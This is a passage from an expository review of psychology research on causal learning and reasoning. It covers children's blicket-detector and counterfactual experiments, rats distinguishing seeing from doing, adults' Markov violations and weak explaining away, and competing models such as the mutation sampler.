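Some of the adults in these experiments had probably learned in school that a correlation need not reflect a cause, which young children have not been taught. If young children also treat acting differently from watching, the distinction is unlikely to be just a product of education. Studies of children can also show whether people learn to reason about interventions before counterfactuals.

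### The blicket detector

*Detecting blickets* (Gopnik and Sobel, 2000) introduced a box that lit up and played music when someone put certain objects on it. Children aged 2 to 4 were told that an object that set off the box was a "blicket". An assistant secretly operated the box, but neither children nor adults guessed this. Because the box and the word were new, children could not rely on what they already knew.

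In *A theory of causal learning in children* (2004), the psychologist Alison Gopnik and her colleagues reviewed the experiments that followed. In one of them, 3- and 4-year-olds had to decide which of two blocks were blickets after seeing four trials:

1. Block A goes on the box alone, and the box lights up.
2. Block B goes on alone, and nothing happens.
3. Both blocks go on, and the box lights up.
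4. Both blocks go on again, and the box lights up again.

The box lit up all three times that A was on it and two of the three times that B was. To work out that B does nothing, a child has to compare trials with A on the box separately from trials with A off it. With A on the box, it lights up whether B is there (trials 3 and 4) or not (trial 1). With A off the box, B doesn't light it (trial 2). Someone who knows whether A is on the box therefore can't predict the light any better by also knowing whether B is. Statisticians say that A "screens off" B from the light. This pattern follows from the Markov condition if A is the light's only cause.

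The children called A a blicket 96% of the time and B 41%. They could have done this by counting how often each block worked, so the experimenters also ran a version with the same counts. Each block went on alone three times. A worked every time, while B failed once and then worked twice. In this version, the children called A a blicket 97% of the time and B 82%. Many of the wrong answers about B in the original version may have come from young children's tendency to say yes. When the experimenters instead asked 30-month-olds which of the two was the blicket, 78% chose A in the original version and 47% in the version where both blocks worked.

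Children might still have been attaching a word to a block without thinking the block did anything. In a further experiment, 3- and 4-year-olds saw block B fail to set off the box by itself and block A set it off. The experimenter then put B back beside A while the music played, and asked, "Can you make it stop?" In 75% of cases, the children removed A and left B. They had never seen anyone stop the box by removing a block, so they could not have been imitating or repeating an action that had worked before.

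The Rescorla-Wagner rule from the previous section can explain which block the children called a blicket, if we assume very fast learning. It has more trouble explaining how children learn about a block from a trial in which that block is absent. In another experiment, blocks A and B set off the box together twice, and then A went on alone. If half of all blocks are blickets, three possibilities are equally likely after the joint trials: only A is a blicket, only B is, or both are. If A then fails to set off the box alone, B must be the blicket, but if A succeeds, the probability that B is a blicket falls from 2/3 to 1/2.

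Children aged 3 and 4 called B a blicket every time when A had failed, but only 31% of the time when A had worked. The original Rescorla-Wagner rule predicts no difference, because it changes the strength of only the cues that are present. Some psychologists have since modified the rule so that a cue loses strength when the outcome occurs without it, and some evidence suggests that rats learn in a similar way. The result therefore rules out the original rule but not every associative account.

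Gopnik and colleagues' experiments with puppets are stronger evidence that children understand interventions. Two puppets, X and Y, move up and down together, and 4-year-olds hear that one special puppet always makes the other move. The experimenter then reaches over the stage and moves Y by hand, while X stays still. X would have moved too if Y were the special puppet, so X must be special, and the hand has temporarily replaced it as the cause of Y's movement. The children chose X 78% of the time, compared with 31% when the experimenter put a rock in front of Y instead of moving it.

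The children might have been reacting only to the one time Y failed to move X, so another 32 children saw one puppet move without its partner on one of six trials. For half of them, the experimenter moved the puppet by hand only on that trial. For the others, the experimenter moved the same puppet by hand on all six trials, and its partner followed on five. The puppets moved together equally often in both groups. But 10 of the 16 children who saw the single intervention consistently denied that the hand-moved puppet was special, compared with 1 of the 16 who saw the hand every time. In a preliminary study, 16 children saw the experimenter move each puppet by hand while the other stayed still. Nine of them then said that something else, such as the person behind the stage, was moving both puppets.

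### When children trust their own actions

In *Young children infer causal strength from probabilities and interventions*, Kushnir and Gopnik (2005) tested how much children trust the results of their own actions, and whether they notice when something else could explain those results. An experimenter put each of two blocks, A and B, on a detector twice, and 4-year-olds then tried each block once. In the most revealing trials, A set off the detector both times for the experimenter but not for the child, while B set it off only for the child. A had therefore worked two times in three and B one time in three, but only 21% of the children chose A as the best block for setting off the detector. When the experimenter carried out all the tests, with identical results, 63% chose A.

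The children may have just been repeating an action that had worked, or may have remembered their own actions better. Kushnir and Gopnik therefore ran a second experiment, in which they asked 4- and 6-year-olds which block had "more special stuff inside". Again, only 33% chose A when it had failed for them and B had worked. The children then repeated the sequence, but the experimenter flipped a switch that also set off the machine at the moment they put B on it, and 69% chose A.

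The lights still came on just as the child acted, so the children were not relying on timing alone. They seem to have recognised that the switch could explain the result. But the trial with the switch always came last, so practice may have contributed to the difference. Kushnir and Gopnik suggest that children normally trust their own actions because they think other causes are less likely to interfere with them. For example, when a block failed for the experimenter, some children said she wasn't pushing hard enough.

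### Toddlers who predict but do not act

In all these experiments, the children saw a person acting on objects, and many of them heard that blickets "make the machine go". *Just do it?* (Bonawitz, Ferranti and colleagues, 2010) removed both the person and the causal language. A block slid across a stage by itself until it touched a base, and a toy plane wired to the base lit up and spun. After four repetitions, the block touched the base but the plane stayed off. Sixteen of 18 toddlers (average age 24 months) looked at the plane in anticipation, as did 16 of 18 preschoolers (average age nearly 4).

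The experimenter then gave the children the block and asked, "Can you make the toy go?" Ten of the 16 preschoolers who had looked at the plane moved the block to the base within a minute, but none of the 16 toddlers did. When the experimenter slid the block most of the way as a hint, 14 toddlers completed the movement, but none of them then looked to see whether the plane would start. The toddlers had learned to predict the plane from the block's movement, but showed no sign of expecting the plane to start when they moved the block themselves.

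In further experiments, Bonawitz and colleagues changed the demonstration. The table shows how many of the toddlers who moved the block, with or without a hint, then looked at the plane.

| What the toddlers saw or heard | Looked at the plane after moving the block |
|---|---|
| The block moves by itself | 0 of 14 |
| The same, but the plane always starts | 1 of 14 |
| A person appears to move the block | 13 of 16 |
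| The block moves by itself, then a person moves it once | 9 of 16 |
| The plane is attached directly to the base | 11 of 16 |
| "The block can make it go", then "Can you make it go?" | 8 of 16 |
| "The block can make it go", then "Can you turn on the toy?" | 10 of 16 |
| "See the block? Here it goes!" | 1 of 16 |

These results make it unlikely that the toddlers failed because they were afraid of the moving block or uninterested in the plane. Bonawitz and colleagues suggest that very young children may learn what predicts what, and what actions achieve, without yet treating both as knowledge about causes. Causal language might help children connect the two. Alternatively, the toddlers may already have been able to connect prediction with action but did not think this sequence was causal. That would be reasonable, since one event can reliably precede another without causing it. The experiments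 do not show which explanation is right, and comparisons between the experiments need some caution because the researchers did not assign children to them at random.

When toddlers watch a person, they can do better than the failures in the table suggest. In *Causal learning from probabilistic events in 24-month-olds*, Waismeyer, Meltzoff and Gopnik showed toddlers an adult putting two objects on a box, and a marble sometimes came out of a machine 30 cm away. One object produced a marble four times in six and the other twice in six, and the adult did not describe the causes. When toddlers were given the objects, 23 of 32 put the more effective one on the box first. In a second experiment, both objects produced four marbles, but one took six attempts and the other twelve. Toddlers again preferred the more effective object, so they were not just counting successes.

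### Holding the actual facts fixed

A child can know how to stop a machine without being able to say what would have happened if no one had started it. In 1996, Harris, German and Mills tested children's counterfactual reasoning with a story about a girl who walks across a clean floor in muddy shoes. When asked what would have happened if she had taken her shoes off, most 3-year-olds said the floor would be clean.

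The psychologists Eva Rafetseder and Josef Perner object that this question does not require counterfactual reasoning. A child who knows that clean feet leave clean floors can answer it without thinking about what happened in the story. They call this basic conditional reasoning. In Pearl's terms, the child makes the change and works out what normally follows, but skips the first step, which carries the facts of the actual case over into the imagined one.

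A question can tell the two kinds of reasoning apart only if its answer depends on what actually happened in the story. In a later version, Susie and Max both walk in with muddy shoes, and the experimenter asks what the floor would be like if Susie had taken hers off. It would still be dirty because of Max's shoes, although the general rule about clean feet suggests it would be clean. In another story, which needs no second cause, a doctor who is in the park instead of at the hospital receives an emergency call from a swimming pool. Without the call he would have been in the park, but a child who relies on what doctors usually do will say the hospital.

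Rafetseder, Cristi-Vargas and Perner (2010) found that even the youngest children mostly answered correctly when both kinds of reasoning gave the same answer. When the answers differed, even the older children had unusual difficulty. In the later study with Susie and Max, children did not reliably say that the floor would be dirty until they were about 12.

In *Children's Counterfactual Reasoning About Causally Overdetermined Events*, Nyhout, Henke and Ganea (2017) argue that this story underestimates children. Susie and Max come in together, so a child might reasonably think that Max would have taken his shoes off if Susie had. A child with this causal model who holds everything else fixed should answer "clean", which the experimenters would mark wrong. A child might also take the question to be about both children's shoes.

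Nyhout and colleagues therefore gave 98 children aged 6 to 8 either stories like the originals or new versions in which the two events had separate reasons. In one new version, Susie comes in for juice and Max later runs in for a bandage. Children who heard the new versions did better than chance, while those who heard stories like the originals, which were more ambiguous, did not.

In a second experiment, 64 children heard about the same two events in different orders. In one order, Heidi reaches for a leaking cup of paint and knocks over another cup. Without the leak, she would not have reached for it, and the table would be clean. In the other order, she knocks over a cup and then notices that another is leaking, so the table would be covered in paint even if one of the two events had not happened. Eight-year-olds did better than chance in both orders. Six-year-olds did so only when the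 leak led to the spill, and in that order the general rule gave the right answer to half the questions.

Nyhout and Ganea (2019), in *Mature counterfactual reasoning in 4- and 5-year-olds*, replaced the stories with a version of the blicket detector. Children first saw which blocks made it light up. They then watched someone put two blocks on it at once and answered questions such as whether it would still be lit if she had not put on the red one. If both blocks worked, the correct answer was yes. In the other cases only one of the two blocks worked, and children were asked what would have happened without that block or without the other one. Each child answered two questions of each of these three kinds.

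A child could answer such questions by looking at the remaining block on the screen, or by thinking about what would happen next time. So in their last experiment, Nyhout and Ganea put the blocks on one after the other and blanked the screen before asking about the second block.

| Age and version | Both questions about two working blocks correct | All six questions correct |
|---|---|---|
| 3, blocks visible | 66% | 16% |
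| 4, blocks visible | 72% | 44% |
| 5, blocks visible | 91% | 66% |
| 4, screen blank | 75% | 45% |
| 5, screen blank | 85% | 60% |

A child who guessed would get both questions about two working blocks right 25% of the time and all six questions right less than 2% of the time. The 3-year-olds' 66% is less impressive than it looks, because several of them said yes to everything. When Nyhout and Ganea gave no credit to children who always said yes or always said no, the 3-year-olds no longer did better than chance, but the 4- and 5-year-olds still did better than chance on the questions about two working blocks.

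These results count against the view that young children consider only the block named in the question, because to answer correctly they had to remember that another working block was on the box. But the task is much easier than the firing squad. The children had seen every relevant fact, whereas someone reasoning about the firing squad has to infer from the prisoner's death that the officer gave an order. When the screen was blank, the children could also have recalled that the light was already on before the second block arrived. Nyhout and Ganea count this as counterfactual reasoning and think that people often do the same in everyday life.

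### Why the estimated ages differ so much

The ages at which children first succeed range from about 3½ to 12, depending on the task.

| What the child has to undo | Age at which children first succeed |
|---|---|
| One girl's muddy shoes | about 3½ |
| One of two working blocks on a light box | 4 |
| One of two discs rolling towards a toy pig | 6 to 7 |
| One of two unconnected mishaps in a story | 8 |
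| One of two children's muddy shoes | about 12 |

Part of the disagreement is about how broadly to define counterfactual reasoning. A broad definition can include even pretend play. Under a narrow definition, the review *Thinking about possibilities* puts the start at around age 4 to 6. *A plausible role of imagination in pretend play, counterfactual reasoning* explains that Beck, Riggs and Burns see a series of developments, in which children come to create imaginary worlds, treat something false as if it were true, represent several possibilities, and compare them.

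The tasks also make different demands. In McCormack and colleagues' (2018) toy pig study, children had to learn several rules about ramps and pegs before they could answer. Stories about people leave more room for doubt than machines do, because Max might have changed his mind, while a block that always works will work again. The grammar of "if she had not put" may be hard for 3-year-olds. Researchers also set different standards for success. McCormack and colleagues found that children did better than chance at 6 to 7 but reached near-perfect scores only at 8 to 9, so the age at which children succeed depends on the standard used.

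### Rats that make their own tone

In *Just do it?*, Bonawitz and colleagues quote a thought experiment by Michael Tomasello and Josep Call in which an ape sees the wind shake a branch and fruit fall to the ground. Tomasello and Call suggest that most primatologists would be astonished if the ape then shook the branch itself just from having watched the wind. Bonawitz and colleagues knew of no study in which an animal had invented a suitable new action after only watching one event predict another. One study suggested that dogs do not invent such actions.

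Blaisdell and colleagues (2006) tested whether rats distinguish an event they observe from one they produce. The rats learned that a light went with a tone and also with food. When they later heard the tone, they expected food. But when they produced the tone themselves by pressing a lever, they no longer expected food.

A causal model in which the light causes both the tone and the food predicts this difference, because a tone the rat made itself is not evidence that the light came on. Adults showed the same pattern in the common-cause story about chimpanzees, but they only imagined the intervention, while the rats carried it out.

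Penn and Povinelli (2007) and Dwyer, Starns and Honey (2009) criticised this work, and three of the four original researchers replied to critics in a 2008 paper with another colleague. A simpler explanation to rule out is that pressing a lever distracts a rat or leaves it less free to look for food. When a sound leads directly to food, pressing a lever to make that sound should reduce the rat's expectation of food if the rat is distracted, but not if it is using a causal model. Even if the causal explanation is right, the result would show only that rats draw different conclusions from seeing and doing, not that they can turn what they have watched into a plan or think about what would have happened otherwise.

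### Do the abilities arrive separately?

Children seem to reason about interventions before they can answer counterfactual questions that require holding the other facts fixed. At 24 months, many can choose an effective action after watching an adult, but the earliest good evidence of the counterfactual ability is at age 4. This comparison is rough because the counterfactual tasks require more language and memory. The 3-year-olds in Nyhout and Ganea's study had identified which blocks worked the lights, yet few answered all the counterfactual questions correctly. However, remembering which blocks worked is easier than imagining a change. Beck and colleagues (2006) made a closer comparison by asking similar questions about the future and the past. Children succeeded at a younger age when asked what would happen next time than when asked what would have happened.

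If these results are right, young children do not need the narrow kind of counterfactual reasoning to identify a cause, at least on a simple machine, but they may still need the broad kind. A child who removes block A to stop the music presumably expects the music to stop without it, and Woodward would count this expectation as a counterfactual thought.

Studies of somewhat older children have produced mixed results on how closely the abilities are linked. *Preschool children learn causal structure from conditional interventions* (Schulz, Gopnik and Glymour, 2007) found that preschoolers who had worked out the structure of a toy with gears could also predict the effects of interventions on it, and that their answers to counterfactual questions fitted what they had learned. In other studies, children aged 5 to 7 worked out a causal structure from the order of events, but their counterfactual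 answers did not reflect that structure. Nyhout and colleagues mention one possible reason: knowledge gained from timing may not help children reason about interventions. If so, a child can correctly say which event caused another without having a causal model she can use to work out how changing one event would affect the others.

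## Where people break the rules of causal networks

Most of the experiments so far checked whether people's answers moved in the right direction. A stricter test asks for several probabilities about one small network, because the network limits which combinations of answers are consistent. In the usual task, people learn a few links, such as "Low interest rates cause small trade deficits", often with a sentence about why each one holds. They then hear the state of one or two variables in a new case and estimate the chance that another is present. (Researchers have since given the same task to language models.) People tend to violate the Markov condition and to explain away too little.

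### What the network requires

Rottman and Hastie (2015), in *Do Markov Violations and Failures of Explaining Away Persist with Experience?*, taught 51 students about measurements of the human body, such as how much water, protein and fructose the gut absorbs, each of which could be high or low. The students learned a chain (X → Y → Z), a common-cause network (X ← Y → Z) and a common-effect network (X → Y ← Z), each with different measurements. For each network, they saw a diagram of the arrows and then 32 healthy people, one at a time. The table shows how many people had high X and how many had low X for each combination of Y and Z. The chain and the common-cause network had the same counts, and the common-effect network had different ones.

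| Y and Z | Chain or common cause: high X | Chain or common cause: low X | Common effect: high X | Common effect: low X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both high | 9 | 3 | 6 | 4 |
| Y high, Z low | 3 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| Y low, Z high | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| Both low | 3 | 9 | 4 | 8 |

In the chain and the common-cause network, 9 of the 12 people with high Y and high Z have high X, and 3 of the 4 people with high Y and low Z have high X. Both fractions are 0.75, as the Markov condition requires, so someone who knows Y should ignore Z when estimating X.

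In the common-effect network, X and Z are unrelated until Y is known. Of the 14 people with high Y, 10 have high X. Among those 14, X is high in 6 of the 10 people with high Z and in all 4 with low Z, because in these data Y is never high without a cause. Someone who explains away correctly should therefore judge the probability of high X, given high Y, to be 0.71 when Z is unknown, 0.60 when Z is high and 1 when Z is low.

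### How far people depart from it

With Y high in the chain, the students' mean estimate for X was 0.78 when Z was high and 0.59 when Z was low. In the common-cause network, the means were 0.77 and 0.65. In the common-effect network, they were 0.70 with Z high, 0.59 with Z unknown and 0.69 with Z low, so on average the students did not explain away. But when they knew nothing about Y, they correctly gave almost the same estimate for X whether Z was high (0.52) or low (0.51).

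Of the 51 students, 44 gave higher estimates when the irrelevant variable was high, so these averages reflect most of the group rather than a few confused students. For 19 of the 44, the difference was statistically significant in their own answers. None of the other seven students showed a significant difference in the opposite direction. The students earned 8 cents for each correct answer and had seen all the data they needed, which makes carelessness or missing information a less likely explanation.

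An earlier study found more variation between people. Rehder and Burnett (2002), in *Inferring Unobserved Category Features With Causal Knowledge*, told 18 people about an invented category with four features, one of which caused the other three. In one version, a shrimp's high level of a neurotransmitter caused a long flight response, a fast sleep cycle and a high body weight. Under the Markov condition, if the neurotransmitter level is known to be high, the presence or absence of two effects should not change the probability of the third. But on a 100-point scale, the mean rating for the third effect rose from 70.5 when neither of the others was present to 80.9 with one and 92.8 with both. Eight of the 18 people followed the Markov condition, three based their ratings mainly on how many features were present, and seven fell in between.

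Another 18 people learned that each feature occurs in 75% of the category's members, but learned nothing about causes. Their ratings also rose with the number of other features present, from 37.4 with none to 73.7 with all three. People may therefore expect typical features to go together even when they know of no causal link between them.

In their second study, Rottman and Hastie gave 50 students exact values from 0 to 100. When Y is described only as "high", people could reasonably take a low Z as a sign that Y is only just high, but exact values rule this out. The students still violated the Markov condition in the common-cause network, though not reliably in the chain. They also explained away, but too little. For a given value of the effect, each extra point on one cause should have lowered their estimate of the other by 0.8 points, but the actual drop was smaller (95% confidence interval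 0.14 to 0.42).

By 2025, more than a dozen studies had found Markov violations. In most studies people explain away, but less than the causal structure implies. Cruz, Hahn and colleagues (2020) make the same point in *Explaining Away, Augmentation, and the Assumption of Independence*. People also give answers too close to 50%, a habit called conservatism.

### Imagining a few concrete cases

Davis and Rehder propose in *A Process Model of Causal Reasoning* that people imagine a few concrete states of the system and count them instead of calculating these probabilities. They call their model the mutation sampler.

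1. Start with a state in which every variable is present or every variable is absent. Such states come to mind easily, because no cause in them lacks its effect and no effect lacks its cause.
2. Pick one variable at random and imagine it changed.
3. Compare the probabilities of the new state and the current one. Move to the new state if it is at least as probable. If it is less probable, move with a probability equal to the ratio of the two, and otherwise count the current state again.
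4. Repeat this perhaps a dozen times, then stop and read the answer from the states visited.

In symbols, the rule in step 3 is

P(move) = min(1, P(new state) / P(current state))

In the common-cause network above, everything is high in 9 cases and only Z is low in 3, so a reasoner in the first state who considers switching Z to low does so a third of the time. She doesn't need the whole table, because the ratio depends only on the links around the variable she is changing. Statisticians use the same rule, the Metropolis-Hastings algorithm, to estimate distributions that are too large to calculate. After thousands of steps, the share of visits to each state matches its true probability.

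A reasoner who stops sampling early visits the starting states too often. Suppose she counts only four states, including the one she starts from, and starts equally often with everything high and everything low. Averaged over many runs on the common-cause network, her visits imply that X is high with probability 0.87 when Y and Z are both high. The correct probability is 0.75. When Y is high and Z is low, her visits imply exactly 0.75, because neither starting state has that combination. The difference between these two estimates is a Markov violation. It shrinks as she takes more samples, with the higher estimate falling to 0.82 with eight states and 0.77 with 32.

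Explaining away weakens for the same reason. In the common-effect network, the extra visits to the state with everything high raise her estimate for X from the correct 0.60 to 0.76 when Y and Z are both high. When Y is high and Z is low, her estimate is still 1. Learning that the other cause is present rather than absent therefore lowers her estimate by 0.24 instead of the correct 0.40.

Davis and Rehder compared the sampler with exact calculation on published data from 690 people in 19 experimental conditions. The sampler fitted better in all 19, even after a penalty for its extra parameter. It fitted worse when it started from random states, and slightly worse when it could jump to any state instead of changing one variable at a time. This suggests that the starting point matters most for these judgements.

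### Links that prevent their effects

The sampler also correctly predicted a new result, which is more convincing than a good fit to old data. In the networks discussed so far, every cause made its effects more likely. If a cause instead produces one effect and prevents another, a reasoner should no longer start from a state with everything present. They should start with the cause and the first effect present and the second effect absent, or with only the second effect present. The two effects will then seem to exclude each other, and the Markov violations should change direction. Rehder and Davis (2021) found this reversal in an experiment with 72 students, reported in *Testing a Process Model of Causal Reasoning With Inhibitory Causal Links*. When the cause prevented both effects, the violations were in their usual direction, as the sampler also predicts.

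Rehder (2025), in *A Magic Act in Causal Reasoning*, looked for a network that would remove the violations. In this network, X causes A and B, A prevents Z, and B causes Z. If X is present, A and B should be too, but then Z should be both absent and present. No state agrees with all four links, so the reasoner has no obvious state to start from. If she starts from a random one, her errors should no longer be biased in one direction.

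In the experiment, 112 students at New York University reasoned about networks concerning economics, weather or society. For half of the students, all four links made their effects more likely. The others read the same descriptions, except that one of the two links into Z was preventive. Each student made 32 probability judgements, with the links on the screen throughout. In the important questions, they knew the state of X but not of Z, and estimated A from B or B from A. Once X is known, A and B should be independent in every version.

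When all the links were positive, students' estimates for A or B averaged 9.6 points higher when the other was present than when it was absent. When one link was preventive, the average difference was about 2.5 points in size and not statistically significant, whichever of the two links it was. The three groups differed significantly (p = 0.004). The evidence that the violations disappeared rather than shrank is modest. The data were at least 2.6 times as likely if there was no violation as if there was one.

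The detailed fits add little to this. In the groups with a preventive link, the version with random starting states fitted only slightly better than the version that started with everything present or absent, and exact calculation fitted slightly better than both. Rehder points out that a sampler with random starting states only approximates exact calculation and is penalized for an extra parameter, so it was bound to fit worse on that measure.

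### Doubting the experimenter's model

A person might also break the rules because she reasons correctly but does not fully believe what the experimenter told her. Marchant, Quillien and Chaigneau (2023), in *Uncertainty can explain apparent mistakes in causal reasoning*, describe a reasoner with two hypotheses. Under H, the experimenter's network is right. Under H*, the variables have nothing to do with each other and each is present half the time. She averages over the two:

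P(X, Y, Z) = P(X, Y, Z | H) P(H) + P(X, Y, Z | H*) P(H*)

The Markov condition holds under each hypothesis about the common-cause network, but not when a reasoner averages over them, because Z is evidence about which hypothesis is right. Suppose she starts out 59% confident in the network (H) rather than the alternative (H*). If Y and Z are both high, as they tend to be when the link between them works, her confidence rises to 68%. If Y is high and Z is low, it falls to 42%. In both cases X has a probability of 0.75 under H and 0.5 under H*, so her estimate for X is 0.67 in the first case and 0.60 in the second.

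Marchant and colleagues got the 59% figure by fitting this model to the answers of 43 people who had learned from the same case counts as Rottman and Hastie's students. The model's typical error was 5 percentage points, compared with 11 for exact calculation with the network alone, and it fitted 40 of the 43 people better. It also explains conservatism, because H* pulls every answer towards 50%. *Breaking the chains of independence* develops the idea mathematically and also uses it to explain the reversed violations with preventive links.

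The table compares the two explanations on Rottman and Hastie's networks. Each row gives the probability that X is high when Y is high. The sampler's figures are a better guide to the direction of the errors than to their size, because they are based on the true strengths of the links, whereas Davis and Rehder fitted the strengths to people's answers.

| Network and state of Z | Correct | Students | Sampler, four states | 59% confident in the network |
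|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common cause, Z high | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.87 | 0.67 |
| Common cause, Z low | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| Common effect, Z high | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.56 |
| Common effect, Z unknown | 0.71 | 0.59 | 0.81 | 0.62 |
| Common effect, Z low | 1 | 0.69 | 1 | 0.71 |

A confidence of 59% seems low for people who have studied a diagram and 32 matching cases. Marchant and colleagues suggest that inattention or random answers may have pulled the estimate down. In a later paper, *Rationally uncertain*, Marchant, Puebla and colleagues (2024) fitted the model to data in which people who had only read about a network made larger errors than people who had only seen cases. In the fitted model, the larger errors came mainly from the readers taking the links to be stronger. The fitted confidence levels did not show that the readers were less sure of the network.

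People may instead be adding causes that the experimenter left out. Suppose a smoke sensor sets off two alarms. If the sensor has detected smoke but one alarm is silent, the power may be off, in which case the other alarm will probably be silent too. Someone who reasons this way violates the Markov condition for the experimenter's network but respects it for her own, which includes the power supply. Park and Sloman found larger violations when two links worked by the same mechanism than when they worked by different ones, as one would expect if people imagine a hidden factor that can disable similar links together.

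### Telling the explanations apart

The sampler's rivals can also explain why the violations reverse, so the reversal does not favour the sampler. When a cause is supposed to prevent one effect and that effect occurs anyway, someone who doubts the network will lose confidence in it, and so lose her reason to expect the other effect. Someone who suspects a hidden disabler will reach the same conclusion.

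Rehder's 2025 result is harder to explain with these rival accounts. Making one of the links that point to Z preventive instead of positive does not change how X, A and B are related when Z is unknown. People should therefore make the same errors in both versions if they are choosing between the experimenter's network and no network at all, or if they imagine a hidden factor that disables X's effects. A defender of these accounts could reply that the odd preventive link made students doubt the rest of the description, or change their estimates of the other links' strength.

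Time pressure poses a problem for the sampler. If it is right, people with more time should be able to visit more states and so make smaller errors. Kolvoort, Fisher and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistic causal reasoning under time pressure*, gave people 6, 9 or 20 seconds to answer. Shorter deadlines made people less accurate overall and more conservative, but Markov violations and weak explaining away did not change. The sampler could still fit these results if people stop after a few states however much time they have. Consistent with this, Rehder found in *Independence and dependence in human causal reasoning* that answers that break the Markov condition sometimes come from careful thought.

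Kolvoort and colleagues' results also fit poorly with the uncertainty explanation. Under that explanation, the same doubt about the network causes both conservatism and Markov violations, yet only conservatism grew under time pressure. People were also less confident when they gave conservative answers, but not when they violated the Markov condition or failed to explain away. However, how confident people are in an answer is not quite a measure of how confident they are in the network.

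Comparing similar and different mechanisms is a better test of the uncertainty explanation. Someone who finds that one link works has more reason to trust a link with a similar mechanism than one with a different mechanism, so Park and Sloman's result fits this explanation as well as it fits the hidden-cause explanation. The sampler does not directly predict the result, because its starting states depend only on whether links are positive or preventive.

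The explanations also make different predictions about whether two causes should seem related when their effect is unknown. On Rottman and Hastie's common-effect network, where X and Z are the causes, a sampler that stops after four states gives X a probability of 0.65 when Z is high and 0.33 when Z is low. The uncertain reasoner gives 0.50 in both cases, which is close to what the students said. In most other studies, though, people did treat the causes as related, as the sampler predicts. A hidden cause of both X and Z would also make them seem related, so it cannot be why Rottman and Hastie's students failed to explain away.

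The sampler also predicts that one person will give different answers to logically equivalent questions, because each answer comes from a new run. *Models of Variability in Probabilistic Causal Judgments* tested this with repeated versions of the same questions. According to Rehder, the sampler explained the variation better than mistakes in moving the response marker or reading the question did. Several of these processes may well operate at once, as Marchant and colleagues allow.

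### Wrong answers from a causal model

If any of these three explanations is right, people still have a causal model. People who sample need the model to judge which states are more probable, doubtful reasoners give it a weight, and people who imagine a hidden disabler add to it. Those who sample calculate only approximately, but under the other two explanations people's calculations could be exact and cover different possibilities from the ones the experimenter had in mind.

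Rehder and Burnett found that causal knowledge changed people's answers. Among people who learned the causal links, when only one other feature was present, the mean rating for an effect was 70.5 if that feature was its cause and 24.5 if it was another effect of the same cause. A separate group was told nothing about causes but saw 48 examples with the correlations that the links would produce. Their mean ratings in the same two situations were 52.9 and 42.0. People who only counted features would have given the same rating in both situations, and only three of the 18 who learned the links came close to doing that.

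Markov violations are weak evidence about whether people treat suppositions as interventions, because they appear in questions about what to infer from an observation. Someone can overestimate how closely two effects go together and still know that forcing one will not produce the other. In Davis and Rehder's comparison, the sampler also predicted people's choices of interventions better than exact calculation did, so people may use the same rough method to reason about observations and interventions.

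The absence of explaining away is more damaging to the causal network account than the Markov violations. Suppose X causes Y, and someone knows that Y has occurred. Learning that a second cause of Y is present should make X less likely, while learning of a second effect of Y should leave the probability of X unchanged. People who ignore the direction of the arrows will miss this difference. On average, Rottman and Hastie's students did not explain away at all when they were given high and low values. Neither the sampler nor the uncertain reasoner, with the figures above, reproduces this complete absence. When the students had exact values, however, they did lower their estimate of one cause as the other increased.

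## Experiments with counterfactual questions

When people suppose that an event had not happened, they have to decide what else to change. On Pearl's account, they leave the event's causes unchanged, because supposing works like intervening. Sloman and Lagnado call this undoing, and in 2002 they reported four experiments on whether people do it.

### Undoing an event

In the first experiment, 238 students at the University of Texas at Austin each read one of two short arguments. One had the same structure as the firing squad, in which A causes B and C, and B and C each cause D. At the end, students were told that D had definitely occurred. They then answered whether D would still have occurred if B had not, and whether A would still have occurred if B had not. They were not told that A had occurred, but it must have, because nothing else could have led to D. Pearl's answer to both questions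 is therefore yes, while someone who backtracks will answer no to both.

The other argument used plain conditionals such as "If A then B", which allow backtracking, instead of causal links. Of the students who read the causal version, 79% said that A would still have occurred, compared with 36% of those who read the conditionals.

The same students read about a robot that runs on light. A prism splits a beam in two, each half hits its own solar panel, and either half alone is strong enough to start the robot. The students imagined that one half had missed its panel.

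| Question | "Yes" after the causal version | "Yes" after the if-then version |
|---|---|---|
| Would D still have occurred? | 80% | 57% |
| Would A still have occurred? | 79% | 36% |
| Would the robot still have started? | 80% | 63% |
| Would the original beam still have shone? | 71% | 55% |

The wording made less difference with the robot. Sloman and Lagnado suggest that the physical story led more students to read "if" and "then" as cause and effect.

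The causal wording might also have made students surer that A had occurred. In a second, much smaller experiment, students at Brown University were therefore told explicitly that the first cause had occurred. In the abstract problem, 74% of those who read the causal version said that the cause of the missing event would still have occurred, compared with 50% of those who read the conditionals. In the robot problem, the figures were 55% and 45%, and the two versions did not differ reliably.

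These questions left open why the event did not occur. In the third experiment, students read questions in which somebody had stepped in to prevent it, or a lead barrier had blocked the beam. The share who said that the cause would still have occurred rose to 80% in the abstract problem and 75% in the robot problem, but with about 20 students in each group, the increase was not statistically significant.

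The fourth experiment gave clearer evidence. Seventy-eight students read that every rocketship has two components, A and B, and that A causes B to operate. When they supposed that B was not operating, 68% said A would still operate, compared with 89% when they supposed that something had prevented B from operating. Only 3% and 5%, respectively, thought B would operate without A, so the students were not treating the components as unrelated.

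The rocketship problem doesn't describe a particular rocket or a past event, so it shows how people reason about interventions but not whether they carry facts over from the actual world. The first experiment is better evidence that they do, because the students had to work out from D that A had occurred. But the size of the effect depends on the question. In the rocketship problem, about a third of the students backtracked when the reason for B's silence was left open, compared with about a tenth when it was not. In a longer 2005 paper, Sloman and Lagnado found that people undid an event when they were told that something had prevented it, but not when they imagined observing that it had not occurred.

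### Keeping the laws and changing the past

Some counterfactuals make sense only as backtracking. Dehghani, Iliev and Kaufmann give the example "If the lawn were wet, the sprinkler would be on" in *Causal Explanation and Fact Mutability in Counterfactual Reasoning* (2012). Someone who imagines wetting the lawn by an intervention learns nothing about the sprinkler, so on that reading the sentence is true only if the sprinkler is already on, which is not what a speaker would normally mean.

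In 2005 the philosopher Eric Hiddleston proposed a theory that allows such sentences to be true. His reasoner considers only situations that the causal laws permit, and among these only those that differ least from what actually happened. If every link in the firing squad is certain to work, the laws permit just two situations, one in which everything happens and one in which nothing does. So if B had not fired, the officer would not have given the order, C would not have fired and the prisoner would have lived. Pearl's reasoner reaches the opposite conclusion because she allows one breach of the laws, a marksman who does not fire when ordered, and keeps the earlier events unchanged.

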